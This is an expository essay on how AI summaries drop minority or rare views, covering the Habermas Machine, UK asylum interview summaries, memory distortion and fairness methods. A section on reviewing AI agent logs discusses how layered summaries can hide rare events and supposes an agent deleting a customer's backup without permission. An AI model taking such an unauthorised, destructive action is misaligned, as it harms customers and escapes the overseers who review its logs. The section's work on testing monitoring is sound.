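Even after removing every fake response, a government can't tell from the summary alone whether the real respondents would accept it. The Habermas Machine makes their reaction part of the process. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described this system in 2024 and named it after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher known for work on public reasoning. Its purpose is to write a statement that people with different opinions can all endorse. A discussion of one question takes about 15 minutes and goes through these steps:

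1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on the question, for example whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and writes a number of candidate group statements, such as 32.
3. A second model, called a personalized reward model, predicts how much each member would agree with each candidate, based on that member's written opinion. This gives every member a predicted ranking of the candidates.
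4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects the leading candidates. The members rank these themselves, which decides the winner.
5. The members write critiques of the winning statement. The language model uses these, together with the original opinions, to write new candidates, and the system selects among them in the same way.
6. The members choose between the first winner and the revised one.

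The third and fourth steps amount to a simulated election. The system compares many drafts and tries to predict what each person will think of them, whereas an ordinary chatbot writes just one summary. When Tessler and colleagues tested the system with different parts removed, they found that the simulated election contributed most to the members' approval.

The voting rule was the Schulze method. If one candidate statement beats each of the others in one-to-one contests, this method always picks it. Suppose three members of a group want to lower the voting age and two don't, and the group has three candidate statements. Statement A supports the change, B supports it but includes the opponents' worry about pressure from teachers, and C opposes it.

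| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three supporters | A | B | C |
| Two opponents | C | B | A |

A, which leaves out the opponents' worry, beats both B and C by three votes to two and wins, even though everyone ranks B first or second. Now suppose one supporter thinks the worry is fair and prefers B to A. B then beats both A and C by three votes to two and wins. Under this rule, a minority's point survives if enough of the majority are willing to include it, but it isn't guaranteed a place.

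### What the experiments found about minority critiques

*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) reports that 5,734 UK residents took part in the experiments, which covered divisive subjects such as immigration and universal childcare. Participants preferred the AI's group statements to those of human mediators and rated them higher for quality, clarity, informativeness and fairness. The system wrote a statement in seconds, while the mediators took several minutes.

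This comparison comes closer than most to the test that DeliberationBank and the Canadian audit lacked, because people judged human and AI statements about their own group's opinions. But it tested approval, which is an imperfect sign of accuracy, since writers have accepted AI paragraphs that misled readers about the writers themselves. Because the simulated election contributed so much to the result, the AI's advantage may also have come partly from choosing among many drafts. Human mediators might do better too if they could write several versions and find out which one the group was likely to accept.

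The first group statements gave the majority and minority weight roughly in proportion to their numbers. After the critiques, the revised statements gave the minority more weight than its numbers would justify. One plausible reason is that people who already like a statement have little to correct, so most of the useful critiques come from people whose views it left out. The result is encouraging evidence that a language model can put a minority's objection back into a text when the people concerned can point out what is missing.

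The result concerns the weight given to the majority and minority sides, so it doesn't show that the system keeps unusual reasons. A statement could give both sides ample space while using only their most familiar arguments. A participant with a rare reason can at least raise it again in a critique, which someone answering a one-time survey can't do.

Although the revised statements included minority critiques, Sharoff notes that participants' own views were more likely to shift toward the majority. Groups were also less divided after the discussion than before. A minority member might see their objection in the statement, feel that the group has taken it seriously, and then accept the majority's position. That could be a good outcome, but the shift alone doesn't show whether this happened or whether a well-written statement made the majority's view seem more settled than it was.

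### Objections to AI mediation, and the replies

The simulated election depends on accurate predictions about each person. Language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English or have trouble expressing themselves. They may also be worse with unusual opinions, which have fewer examples in their training data. If the reward model wrongly predicts someone's preferences, the system casts that person's simulated vote for a statement they dislike, and a statement they would have preferred may never reach the group.

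Members' real rankings and critiques offer some protection, because members can reject what the system got wrong. Designers can also make the simulated election more cautious by having the system consider several possibilities for a person's preferences, and how likely each one is, instead of relying on one best guess. They can also change how much weight dissatisfied people get. In an earlier system from 2022, Bakker and colleagues tried rules ranging from equal weight for everyone to counting only the person who liked the statement least. Giving the least satisfied person more weight protects a lone dissenter better but also rewards anyone who exaggerates their dislike. Rankings reduce that problem, because nobody can place a statement lower than last.

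A more basic objection is that readers do not always need common ground. A group statement is useful if five people have to agree on something, but an official deciding where to build houses may need to know where people disagree and why. A blind resident could sincerely endorse a statement asking the council to protect riverside paths, and the council could follow it without learning about the sound of the weir. The simplest remedy is to publish the original opinions alongside the statement and tell readers that the statement does not record everything people said.

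Some people will also refuse to take part. Sharoff describes a survey of 1,850 people in Germany, who were less willing to join a discussion if AI would help run it, especially if they were skeptical of AI. The survey did not show them what an AI mediator produces, so experience might change some minds. If it doesn't, skeptics will be underrepresented in these discussions. This would matter most in a consultation about AI, where the government would miss the views it most needed to hear, and a better summary could not recover the views of people who stayed away.

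Supporters reply that existing forms of consultation also exclude people. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, point out that town halls favor people with free time and confidence, and that citizens' assemblies usually have only 50 to 200 members. Open comment periods let everyone write in, but participants rarely respond to each other, and agencies struggle to make sense of so many comments. Enríquez and colleagues argue that AI can summarize thousands of contributions at little extra cost per person, as long as people continue to make the judgments. They concede that preserving minority views is difficult, because these views are often underrepresented in the text used to train models and in the summaries those models produce.

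AI can also help people understand what a government is asking them. The EU-funded project iDem develops tools that simplify official language for people with intellectual disabilities, older people and migrants. Sharoff reports that between 92% and 96% of the sentences the project examined in European Parliament and United Nations documents needed simplifying. Simpler language could increase the variety of views a government receives, because people with unusual views can't contribute them if they don't understand the question.

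Sharoff also suggests that language models could turn emotional or personal stories into the structured arguments that institutions expect. This might help someone whose letter would otherwise seem irrelevant to be heard. But unless the official also received the original letter, they would not see the kind of personal detail that made the Mill Field objection convincing.

### AI summaries in online discussions

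In a consultation, people usually write their comments before anyone summarizes them, but on social media a summary can appear during the discussion and may affect what people write next. Heseltine, Bail and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement*, using two preregistered online experiments with simulated discussion threads.

The summaries improved the quality of people's comments and did not systematically increase toxicity or negative emotion. People who saw them engaged less with the threads and wrote comments that were closer in meaning to the summary. Heseltine and colleagues describe the summaries as anchors that shape the discussion.

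The comments may have become more similar without anyone changing their mind. Someone can use the summary's vocabulary to argue against it, and similarity scores often don't distinguish this from agreement. People may also have stayed closer to the subject, which could partly explain why their comments improved.

But if the effect extends to arguments, leaving out a rare view could do more damage in a discussion than in a final report. Suppose a council runs an online forum about Mill Field, and an AI summary at the top mentions traffic and flooding but leaves out an early comment about the sound of the weir. New visitors read the summary, skip the older comments and write about traffic or flooding. When the tool updates the summary, the comment about the weir is a smaller share of the thread and even less likely to be included.

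A researcher could test for this by showing half the visitors a summary that mentions the weir and the other half one that doesn't, then counting how many in each half discuss it. The count should separate people who repeat the point from people who add to it. If a resident reads about the weir and adds that a neighbor also finds the way home by its sound, the council learns of a second case it would have missed if the summary had left out the first.

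## Oversight and records that rely on AI summaries

A summary of a public consultation can be useful even if it leaves out one resident's objection, because officials can still learn from it what most other people thought. But someone who checks records for problems often needs the one item that differs from the rest, such as a detail in a witness's account or a concern that a single employee raised. If the summary omits that item, nothing in the text prompts the reader to check the source.

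A reader may be right to trust each summary. Suppose 1% of interviews contain a detail that should change the decision, and summaries keep such details 80% of the time. Out of 10,000 interviews, 100 contain such a detail, and 20 of their summaries omit it. The other 9,900 have no such detail to omit. A reader who sees nothing unusual in a summary therefore has about a 1 in 500 chance of missing something, which hardly seems to justify reading a long transcript every time. But if decision-makers rely only on the summaries, they will decide 20 people's cases without seeing a detail that should have changed the decision.

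### AI summaries of UK asylum interviews

The best-documented example comes from the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, which decides asylum claims. Its caseworkers read interview transcripts that can run to 50 pages or more. Since April 2026, all caseworkers have had Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS), a tool that uses a language model to condense the transcript. Much of what the public knows about its performance comes from *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, which reports on a six-month investigation by Open Rights Group, a digital rights organization. It draws on ministers' letters, answers to parliamentary questions and freedom of information responses, and identifies the model as GPT-4o, which is now old.

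Home Office specialists checked 203 of the tool's summaries between April and July 2026. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that 139 passed and 45 (22%) failed. The specialists presumably flagged the other 19, since they give both failed and flagged summaries a second review. Of the 56 summaries reviewed again, 30 failed, or 15% of the original 203. If the specialists chose the 203 at random, the 95% interval for the 22% failure rate is about 17% to 28%.

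According to a freedom of information reply from September, the specialists score each summary on five criteria, but only two can make it fail. A summary fails if it is "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or if it scores 2 or below for factual consistency. A low score for relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts from the interview, does not make it fail.

The 22% therefore does not measure omission. Some of the 45 failures may involve missing facts, because a specialist could judge a summary with a serious gap to be no use for orientation. But a summary could also pass if it described most of a claim correctly and left out the one detail that supports it. The Home Office could show how often this happens by publishing the relevance scores.

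### What the pilot tested

Open Rights Group contrasts the 22% with a figure from the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), which reports that specialists removed 9% of the pilot's summaries because they were inaccurate or had missing information. The two figures use different definitions of a bad summary, so they don't show that the tool became worse.

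During the pilot, the specialists reviewed every summary before a caseworker could see it, which matters more than the difference between the percentages. The Home Office then compared a sample of decisions made with and without the tool. Quality assessors upheld a similar proportion of each, and none of the problems they cited concerned the tool. This is some evidence that ACS did not harm decisions, but it applies only to summaries that had already passed a full check.

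Specialists now check very few summaries. Open Rights Group estimates the share at 0.3%, based on roughly 70,000 cases over four months. The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries it produced, so the true share may be higher. Even if it were ten times higher, 97% of summaries would reach caseworkers without a specialist's check, and the pilot's reassuring result would not apply to them.

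The pilot was also too small to test whether the tool affected some groups of claimants more than others. A model might summarize familiar kinds of claims well and unusual ones less well, and a similar average quality of decisions could hide that difference.

### Who could notice a missing detail

The main safeguard is the caseworker. A ministerial answer republished on Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* page says caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. If they do this carefully, an omission from the summary should do little harm.

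The pilot leaves some doubt about how carefully people read once they have a summary. Caseworkers with the tool took 23 minutes (32%) less to review transcripts. Illingworth argues that the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. That goes a little too far, because users said the summary refreshed their memory and told them what the claim was about, and people who already know a long document's outline can read it faster, though they can also skim it. The evaluation relied on caseworkers' own reports, so it can't show which they did.

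The designers left references to the transcript out of the summaries to keep the pilot simple, so a caseworker who doubted a sentence had to search for its source. References would help caseworkers catch invented or distorted claims, but not omissions.

Caseworkers can report a bad summary to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months, according to Illingworth. If the tool produced just 10,000 summaries in that time and 15% were faulty, that would be 1,500 faulty summaries. Whether caseworkers missed the faults or noticed them and didn't report them, the inbox is a poor guide to how often the tool fails.

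Claimants know best what the summary should contain. They can correct the record of their interview, but they never see the summary. According to another answer on Parallel Parliament, the Home Office gives claimants no details of its processes or tools, and AI has not changed this. Greater Cambridge, by contrast, lets residents correct the AI summaries of their comments on housing.

*An Open Book, On Whose Terms?* (2026) tested AI summaries of older people's activities, based on sensors in their homes, which they could share with relatives. One woman found that her summary reported a nap at a time when she had been at the doctor's. The model had probably inferred the nap from some recorded motion and her usual schedule, replacing an unusual event with a routine one. She noticed the error immediately because she knew where she had been, but her son would have had little reason to doubt the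 summary.

A Home Office spokesperson said that trained caseworkers make the decisions and that the tools only help them navigate interview records and policy information (Bot Mutiny, *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports*, 2026). The independent borders inspector has asked Open Rights Group for more information while deciding what to inspect next year. Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to suspend ACS and a second tool, which searches policy documents, and to commission an independent audit.

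The evidence so far shows a high failure rate in a small sample and very little checking. It does not show that a faulty summary changed anyone's asylum decision, but with so few checks, such a case could easily be missed. The practical benefits are also uncertain. Open Rights Group found that monthly decisions since April 2026 were about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, according to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. Many things affect how quickly a ministry decides claims, so the drop doesn't mean the tool slowed decisions, but the 23 minutes per transcript have not produced an obvious increase in output.

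### A collision missing from 19 of 20 summaries

AI summaries can omit a central event as well as minor details. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) tested AI summaries of two 25-second animated clips. In both, a red car turns at a junction and hits a pedestrian. ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each summarized each clip five times, and 19 of the 20 summaries did not mention that the car hit anyone.

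Lack of space can't explain this, because the prompt set a minimum of 300 words for a factual summary, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026). That is plenty for a clip with one important event. One summary stated that the pedestrian did not enter the road, which suggests that the models failed to recognize the collision rather than recognizing it and leaving it out. A model that summarizes a transcript already has the events in words, so the result is weak evidence of how often it would drop a witness's detail. The figure of 19 out of 20 also comes from only two clips and one prompt, so it isn't a general error rate for video.

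The same researchers then tested how a wrong summary affects a viewer's memory. The 328 people in the main analysis watched one of the clips, which differed mainly in whether the junction had a stop sign or a yield sign. A day or two later, they read a summary of it and answered questions with two options each. When the summary named the correct sign, 83.6% remembered the sign correctly, but when it named the wrong one, only 44.8% did, slightly worse than guessing. They still remembered the rest of the clip, answering the 11 less important questions correctly 91.4% of the time.

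Telling people that AI had written the summary did not protect them. Khusainov's Russian article on the study, *Ошибочные резюме ИИ могут искажать воспоминания о событиях* (2026), reports that among people who read a wrong summary, 46.3% of those who thought AI had written it remembered the sign correctly, compared with 43.4% of those who thought a professional transcriber had written it. The difference was not significant. A person's mistake would probably have had a similar effect. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that misleading information can change what witnesses remember.

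The researchers inserted the wrong sign themselves, so the memory test does not show how often the models' own errors would mislead people. It also tested a false detail rather than an omission. Reading a summary that omits the collision might make people less likely to mention it later, but it might equally make them notice that the summary is wrong.

### Police records and human memory

The memory result matters most when people have to check a summary against what they remember. An asylum caseworker can reopen the transcript, but a police officer who has just taken a long call may have only a recording that nobody has time to play back.

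*Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) describes this problem in connection with Hertfordshire Constabulary, an English police force that tried an AI tool for transcribing calls, creating summaries and drafting reports, then stopped using it. Officers are unlikely to remember a whole conversation well enough to correct the transcript, and accuracy can fall when a victim has a strong accent or is crying. Transcription also produces about a page of text per minute, which makes an AI summary seem necessary, but the summary can lose details that were transcribed correctly.

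These concerns do not establish how often police summaries omit something, and measurements may not exist even for tools in regular use. *From Weapons to Events* (2026) notes that two US police departments routinely used a system that analyzes body-worn camera audio, although nobody had assessed its accuracy. In a separate randomized trial, a tool that drafted reports from such audio did not reduce the time officers took to complete them.

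### AI-written reviews at a research conference

Scientific conferences rely on another kind of record, the peer reviews that organizers use to decide which papers to accept. Reviewers score each submitted paper and explain its strengths and weaknesses. One reviewer who finds a serious flaw can matter more than several who like the paper.

Abdulhai and colleagues examined reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference. An earlier analysis had estimated that language models generated or heavily edited 21% of them. The AI reviews gave scores one point higher on average. They put less weight on a paper's clarity and significance, and more on whether others could reproduce the work, apply it at a larger scale or put it to practical use.

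A generated review contains judgments that came from the model, so most of this probably isn't restatement. Asking a model to turn rough notes into a full review is closer to the earlier writing experiments, but the 21% combines generated and heavily edited reviews. Reviewers also chose whether to use AI, and busy or lenient reviewers may have used it more. Part of the one-point gap would then reflect differences between the reviewers.

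Even so, the shift could affect decisions. If AI raises one of a borderline paper's four review scores by a point, the average rises by 0.25, which may be enough to change the outcome. The change in criteria is harder to see. An organizer who reads a fluent review about reproducibility can't tell whether the model left out the reviewer's doubts about the paper's importance or the reviewer had none.

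### Research findings, news, courts and meetings

There is better evidence on what summaries leave out of scientific papers. Researchers usually limit a conclusion to the people and conditions they studied. "The drug reduced pain in 40 adults over six weeks" is a finding, while "the drug reduces pain" is a broader claim that the study may not support. A summary can turn the first statement into the second just by dropping the qualifiers.

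PsyPost's *AI chatbots often misrepresent scientific studies and newer models may be worse* reports on a test in which researchers compared 4,900 AI summaries with the original texts. Three of the ten models generalized too broadly in 26% to 73% of cases. The researchers also compared AI summaries of medical research with expert summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad generalization were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries.

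Human summarizers can lose qualifiers too, though these experts lost far fewer than the models did. But they were specialists writing for doctors, so a busy official might not do as well. The test also used models such as GPT-4o, so it can't show how current models compare with these experts.

Models told to avoid inaccuracies were nearly twice as likely to generalize as models simply asked for a summary. The instruction may have made them sound more authoritative. Röttger and colleagues also had little success telling models to preserve a writer's stance. Adding "be accurate" to a prompt therefore may not protect the source's qualifiers.

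A summary that changes the emphasis of a text can have a large effect on a reader's decision. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* describes a study that used six language models with 1,000 product reviews, 1,000 media interviews and 8,500 news items. The researchers measured changes in framing and how much summaries relied on the early part of a text. Participants who read AI summaries of positive product reviews said they would buy the product 83.7% of the time, compared with 52.3% for those who read the original reviews. A positive review can still mention a weak battery or a poor manual, and a summary that cuts these makes the product sound better. The figures measure what people said they would buy, so they are weak evidence of how summaries affect people reading news or official reports.

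It is hard to find published tests of how AI summaries treat dissenting judicial opinions, objections in meeting minutes or concerns raised by staff. Without such tests, any claim about how a summary treats a judge's dissent is an inference from studies of other texts. But courts are already making rules for AI. *Summarize This?* (Salyzyn, 2026) reports that the Canadian Judicial Council released updated guidelines in October 2026, a month after several Quebec courts issued their own.

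For courts, at least, a test would be easy to run, because published judgments normally identify any dissent and its author. Researchers could run a recovery test by giving lawyers AI summaries of 100 split decisions and asking what the dissenting judge would have decided and why. The reasons are the important part, since a summary could mention that one judge dissented without giving the argument. Human-written summaries of the same decisions would provide a comparison.

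AI minutes of meetings are hard to check because they may be the only lasting record. Suppose one member of a hospital board says that a new rota will leave a ward without a senior nurse on Sundays, and the chair moves on. The AI minutes might report that the board "discussed staffing and approved the rota". Nobody could later use them to show that a member had warned the board. A researcher would need the recording to find the omission, and could not find it if the hospital had deleted the recording once the minutes were written.

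The person who reads an AI summary of staff concerns may be the person one of those concerns is about. If a summary of 400 survey answers omits one employee's report of falsified safety checks, managers may believe that nobody told them, while the employee may assume that the report reached them.

### Reviewing the activity of AI systems

Organizations that run AI systems have a similar problem with much larger records. AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, can produce long logs of their actions, and a developer with many agents can't have people read them all. One solution is to summarize each session, then summarize those summaries. A reviewer reads the highest-level summaries and opens the sessions that seem to need attention.

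Summarizing many sessions together can reveal things that reading them separately would not. Suppose an agent makes the same small billing error for 400 customers. Each error looks trivial on its own, but a summary of the group could show a pattern that somebody needs to fix. An event that happens only once can be lost, because it reaches the reader only if every layer of summary includes it.

Even an unreliable summary can be much better than the realistic alternative, which is reading a small random sample. If a team has time to read only 200 sessions out of a million, a random sample has a 0.02% chance of including the one session with a serious problem. If layered summaries reported that session only a third of the time, the team would be more than 1,600 times as likely to find out about it. But a reviewer may treat a clean report as evidence that nothing happened, even though the summaries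 would miss two out of three such events.

An AI memory system for video provides some indirect evidence about where details disappear. *Homer* (2026) describes a system that stores notes on long videos at several levels and searches them to answer questions. An LLM judge examined 2,131 wrong answers on a test called M3-Bench and identified the first stage at which each went wrong. It traced over 80% of the errors on one part of the test, and 77% on the other, to the stored notes. In about half of those cases, the system had searched the right place but the notes lacked the necessary detail. In the rest, it had never recorded the fact.

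These are shares of wrong answers, so they don't show how often the system lost a detail overall. Blaming each error on the first stage that failed also attributes more errors to the notes, since the system writes them first. Answering questions about videos is also a different task from reviewing agents. If the pattern carries over, asking better questions about the summaries will not recover most missing events, and reviewers will need to be able to search the original logs.

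### What a rare-event test would need to show

To measure how many events reviewers miss, a developer has to start with events already known to be in the logs, because counting the ones reviewers found doesn't show how many they missed. Researchers could take a set of ordinary logs and add sessions in which, for example, an agent deletes a customer's backup without permission and the log records this plainly. They would then count how many of these events reach the reviewer and record the layer at which each of the others disappeared.

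A perfect score on a small test proves less than it seems to. If a system misses a share q of events, the chance that it misses none out of n is

(1 − q)ⁿ

Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect score:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Planted events, all reported | Miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |
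| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

To support a claim that a system misses fewer than 1 in 100 events, a developer would need to plant about 300 events and have the system miss none. The events would also have to vary, and some kinds should be unknown to the people who write the summarizer's instructions. Otherwise, the test would show only that the system finds what they told it to look for.

The test must also count false alarms. Suppose a million sessions include ten serious events, and the system flags nine of them along with one in every thousand ordinary sessions. Reviewers would receive about 1,009 flagged sessions, nine of them serious. If they had time to open only 200 and couldn't tell which were most urgent, they would see about two of the nine. The system would have detected 90% of the serious events, but reviewers would have seen only about 18% of them.

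The Home Office could run a version of this test without planting anything. Specialists would read a transcript before seeing its summary and write down the facts on which the claim depends. They would then check whether each fact appears in the summary with its meaning intact, and count any missing fact as a failure. This would take longer than the present check because someone has to read the whole transcript. But unlike the current pass mark, it would measure the loss that matters most to the claimant.

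## Methods for keeping minority content

In the check proposed for asylum interviews, a specialist lists the important facts before reading the summary. A summarization tool can similarly list every claim before it writes any prose, so that rare claims are recorded before the word limit applies.

Telling the model to be fair is simple but unreliable. An instruction to preserve the writer's stance made little difference to political paragraphs, and *When Bigger Isn't Better* (Huang, Maab and Yamagishi, 2026) found that the effect of fairness prompts on news summaries depended heavily on the model. Other methods change the procedure or the model itself.

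### Listing claims before writing

*Traceable by Design* describes a system, built for the EU's consultation on digital fairness, that quotes submissions and never paraphrases them. It splits long documents into paragraphs and gives these one at a time to GPT-5 nano, a small model. The model names each topic the paragraph raises and copies at least one supporting quotation word for word. Every quotation stays linked to its paragraph and submission. From 4,322 submissions, the system produced 15,368 topic records and 20,951 quotations.

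Software can check quotations much more easily than paraphrases. In one study, 99.1% of a model's quotations matched the source text. The model may have altered or invented the remaining 190 or so, which is few enough for a person to check.

The model could choose from seven topics set in advance or write a new label. It wrote new labels for 11.4% of the records, or about 1,750. It used 1,458 different new labels, so most must have appeared only once. Some were near-duplicates, such as "Payment Processor Gatekeeping" and "Payment Processor Pressure". But the new labels revealed concerns outside the official topics, including age verification and the ownership of digital goods.

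The researchers merged the new labels into 224 topics. Rare concerns could easily disappear in the merger, so they reviewed the least common labels by hand and also let users see the unmerged list.

The 99.1% shows that the quotations are real, but not that the model found every claim. Some text never reached the model because the system scores paragraphs from PDFs by their length and their mix of letters and digits, and skips those with low scores. *Traceable by Design* warns that this can drop tables, itemized recommendations and short statements of substance. The system records what it skipped, so auditors can check it.

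*What to Make Sense of in the Era of LLM?* (2026) gives some preliminary evidence that language models miss fewer claims when they work step by step. A model that listed facts first covered nine key facts, compared with six when it did the whole analysis at once. Crowdsourced human analysis covered 17. Arguments may be harder to extract than facts. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) says that no robust method for extracting them exists yet, though language models are opening up new approaches.

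The design of the list also affects which views are kept. Aghaebe and colleagues had a model reduce each film review to verdicts on seven aspects, such as plot and pacing. A formula then combined the verdicts, and a model put the result into words. This gave steadier results than letting models combine the reviews as they wrote, and weaker models scored about as well as stronger ones. But the method leaves out any objection that falls outside the seven aspects. The formula also selects the overall description that disagrees least with the critics. If it simply adds up disagreements, and nine critics praise the pacing while one attacks it, the summary will describe the pacing as good.

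An open list, to which the model can add entries, suits unusual viewpoints better than a fixed one. Talk to the City, a tool from the AI Objectives Institute, extracts views before grouping and summarizing them, and lets its operators edit the instructions for each step.

### Quotations, counts and a minority section

Once the list exists, the report can quote from it. A direct quotation prevents softening and keeps the person's voice, but someone still has to choose it, and the choice can leave out the unusual point. For example, "I object to the houses on Mill Field" is an exact quotation from the blind resident's letter, but it omits the resident's point about the weir.

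The list can also be used to report counts. REFER, the prompting method from Huang and colleagues, leaves the counting to the model, and Aghaebe and colleagues note that smaller models may not do it reliably. Software that counts the list entries avoids this problem, but its totals are only as accurate as the labels. It should count people as well as mentions, because one person may mention traffic four times in a long letter.

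A separate minority section can give a full sentence to a group that would get only part of one if space were divided by group size. The argument for it rests more on arithmetic than on experiments. The section needs a fixed rule for what goes in, such as every reason that fewer than three people gave. Without one, the model has to select which rare views to include, and it may pick those that sound most familiar. A busy official might skip a section headed "Minority views", so the main table should refer to it.

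### Training a fairer summarizer

Developers can also train a model to treat groups more evenly. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* describes FairPO, a form of preference training that uses examples chosen for fairness instead of for what raters like.

FairPO first has the model summarize a set of texts that carry group labels, such as positive and negative reviews. It then finds which groups the summary represents most and least fully. It removes a few of the best-represented group's texts and has the model write a second summary, then does the same with the worst-represented group's texts to get a third. FairPO trains the model to imitate the fairest of the three summaries and avoid the least fair, giving extra weight to examples that correct an imbalance that recurs across many summaries.

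The researchers tested three models with seven to nine billion parameters on product reviews and tweets. Lower scores are fairer.

| Model | Unfairness within a summary, before and after | Tilt across all summaries, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 5.14, 4.53 | 1.30, 0.50 |
| Mistral | 5.12, 4.04 | 1.57, 0.43 |
| Gemma 2 | 5.11, 4.15 | 1.35, 0.46 |

FairPO reduced unfairness within a summary, measured by Equal Coverage, by 12% to 21%, and reduced the tilt across summaries by about two-thirds. An LLM judge rated the summaries about as good as before. A prompt that asked for fairness improved these fairness scores less, and it made Llama's and Gemma's summaries clearly worse. People also compared 30 pairs of review summaries, each with one from FairPO and one from a simpler version of the training. They judged FairPO's summary fairer in 18 pairs and the other fairer in nine.

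These gains may not extend to rare views. FairPO selects groups to correct only from those that supply more than 10% of the texts. If 100 people split into groups of 90, 7 and 3, it would exclude both minorities. It also needs a label for every text, and nobody can create a label in advance for a reason that only one person will think of.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* suggests using its trained judge as a reward model to make summaries fairer. But including a rare view barely raises a summary's average score from the judge. If the judge also scores unusual opinions too low, training on its scores could make the loss of minority views worse.

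### Letting participants correct the account

People can check an AI tool's account of their views after it is written. Greater Cambridge includes this check for each resident's comment, and the Habermas Machine includes it as a round of critiques. Beth Simone Noveck (2026), in Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem*, sets a general standard that people should be able to contest how a government's AI represents them.

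Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026) describes Dembrane, a Dutch tool for meetings. Participants talk in small groups and record the conversation on their phones. The tool transcribes the recordings and can analyze them while everyone is still in the room, so participants can challenge the analysis. The company claims almost 3,000 projects, which shows demand but doesn't measure how many errors participants catch.

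Correction depends on people noticing errors and being willing to speak up. In the study of political paragraphs, many writers approved AI versions that misled readers about the writers. In a meeting, a lone dissenter may not want to object again in front of the people who disagreed, so a private way to send corrections would help. Checking also takes time, and the people who have that time may not be typical. Consultation Guru points out that better analysis does not make an unrepresentative group representative.

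### Revising against an audit

Officials can also look for omissions themselves with the Co-creation Provenance Lab, an open-source tool built by Mahajan. An official uploads the responses and a draft summary. The Lab calculates each participant's coverage score and shows which groups the draft covers badly and which key phrases it leaves out. The official then revises the draft and runs the audit again to see whether coverage has improved. The Lab also links each claim in the summary to the closest responses and can create pages where participants check whether the summary represents them.

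Even if its scores are rough, the audit is useful because it can lead an official to comments they might otherwise never open. It becomes less useful if raising the scores becomes the goal. Adding the sentence "Residents said the terrace would shelter the path from the noise of the weir" would probably raise the blind resident's coverage score, even though it turns the complaint into praise. Someone has to read the responses behind a low score before revising, then check the new sentence against them.

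The official should also keep one fixed exclusion threshold for all drafts, because Mahajan's standard one moves with the average.

Mahajan's paper does not report testing whether officials write better summaries with the Lab. It also leaves open whether a system could use the scores to correct a summary automatically.

### Generative social choice

These methods all improve a report, but none guarantees that a given participant's views will appear in it. Some researchers have tried to provide such a guarantee by replacing the summary with a short set of statements, each representing some of the participants.

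Platforms such as Polis and Remesh already select statements this way. Participants write short statements and vote on other people's. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) explains that the full pattern of opinion is hard to work out because each person votes on only a small share of the statements. In *Generative Social Choice* (2023), Fish, Gölz and colleagues instead had a language model write new statements, which might express a shared view better than anything a participant wrote.

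For 100 people and five statements, the process works like this:

1. The model writes a statement that some 20 people would all rate as highly as possible. The lowest rating among the 20 is the one that counts.
2. The model predicts how everyone would rate the statement. The 20 people with the highest predicted ratings are now represented by it and leave the pool.
3. The process repeats with the remaining people until there are five statements.

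Fish and colleagues proved that, if the model does both tasks perfectly, the result satisfies a condition called balanced justified representation. Let n be the number of people and k the number of statements. Let u_i(a) be person i's rating of statement a, and let m(i) be the statement that represents person i. Each statement must represent n/k people, rounded up or down. There must then be no group S, possible statement a and rating t for which all three of these hold:

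- |S| ≥ n/k
- u_i(a) ≥ t for everyone in S
- u_i(m(i)) < t for everyone in S

If every member of a large enough group would rate the same statement t or higher, at least one of them must be given a statement that they personally rate t or higher.

With 100 people and five statements, n/k is 20. Suppose 20 people would all give 5 out of 6 to the statement "Build on the old car park instead." At least one of them must get a statement they rate 5 or higher. All 20 are still in the pool when the model writes the statement that the first of them leaves with, so it could have written the car park statement. Whatever it wrote must therefore have at least 20 ratings of 5 or more. The 20 people who rated it highest leave the pool, so the first member of the group to leave must have given it at least a 5.

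Now suppose three people would all give 6 out of 6 to a statement about the weir. The condition doesn't apply to them because three is fewer than 20, so the result can satisfy the condition even if all three rate their assigned statement at 0.

The guarantee also ensures a good statement for only one member of the group of 20, so it is weaker than it may sound. That is enough if all 20 think alike, because the others will like the same statement, but if they agree about the car park and differ on other things, some may be poorly represented.

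Proportional guarantees do not protect very small minorities. A group must make up a minimum share of the participants to be guaranteed representation, so a larger consultation does not help. With five statements, that share is 20%, or 600 people out of 3,000.

The 90, 7 and 3 split shows what can happen to groups below the cutoff. If the 90 all agree, their views could fill the first four statements, leaving ten of them in the pool with the seven and the three. The last statement has to represent all 20, so the model searches for one that none of them will dislike much. That will probably be a vague compromise, even though the three had a clear position.

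*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* notes that rules guaranteeing proportional representation can ignore a very new but unpopular opinion. It also tests a diversity rule, which keeps adding opinions unlike those already chosen. This gives outliers a better chance but does not guarantee proportional representation. On contested questions about protests, when the list was very short, more people had at least one opinion they approved of under the proportional rules. The diversity rule sometimes did better with somewhat longer lists.

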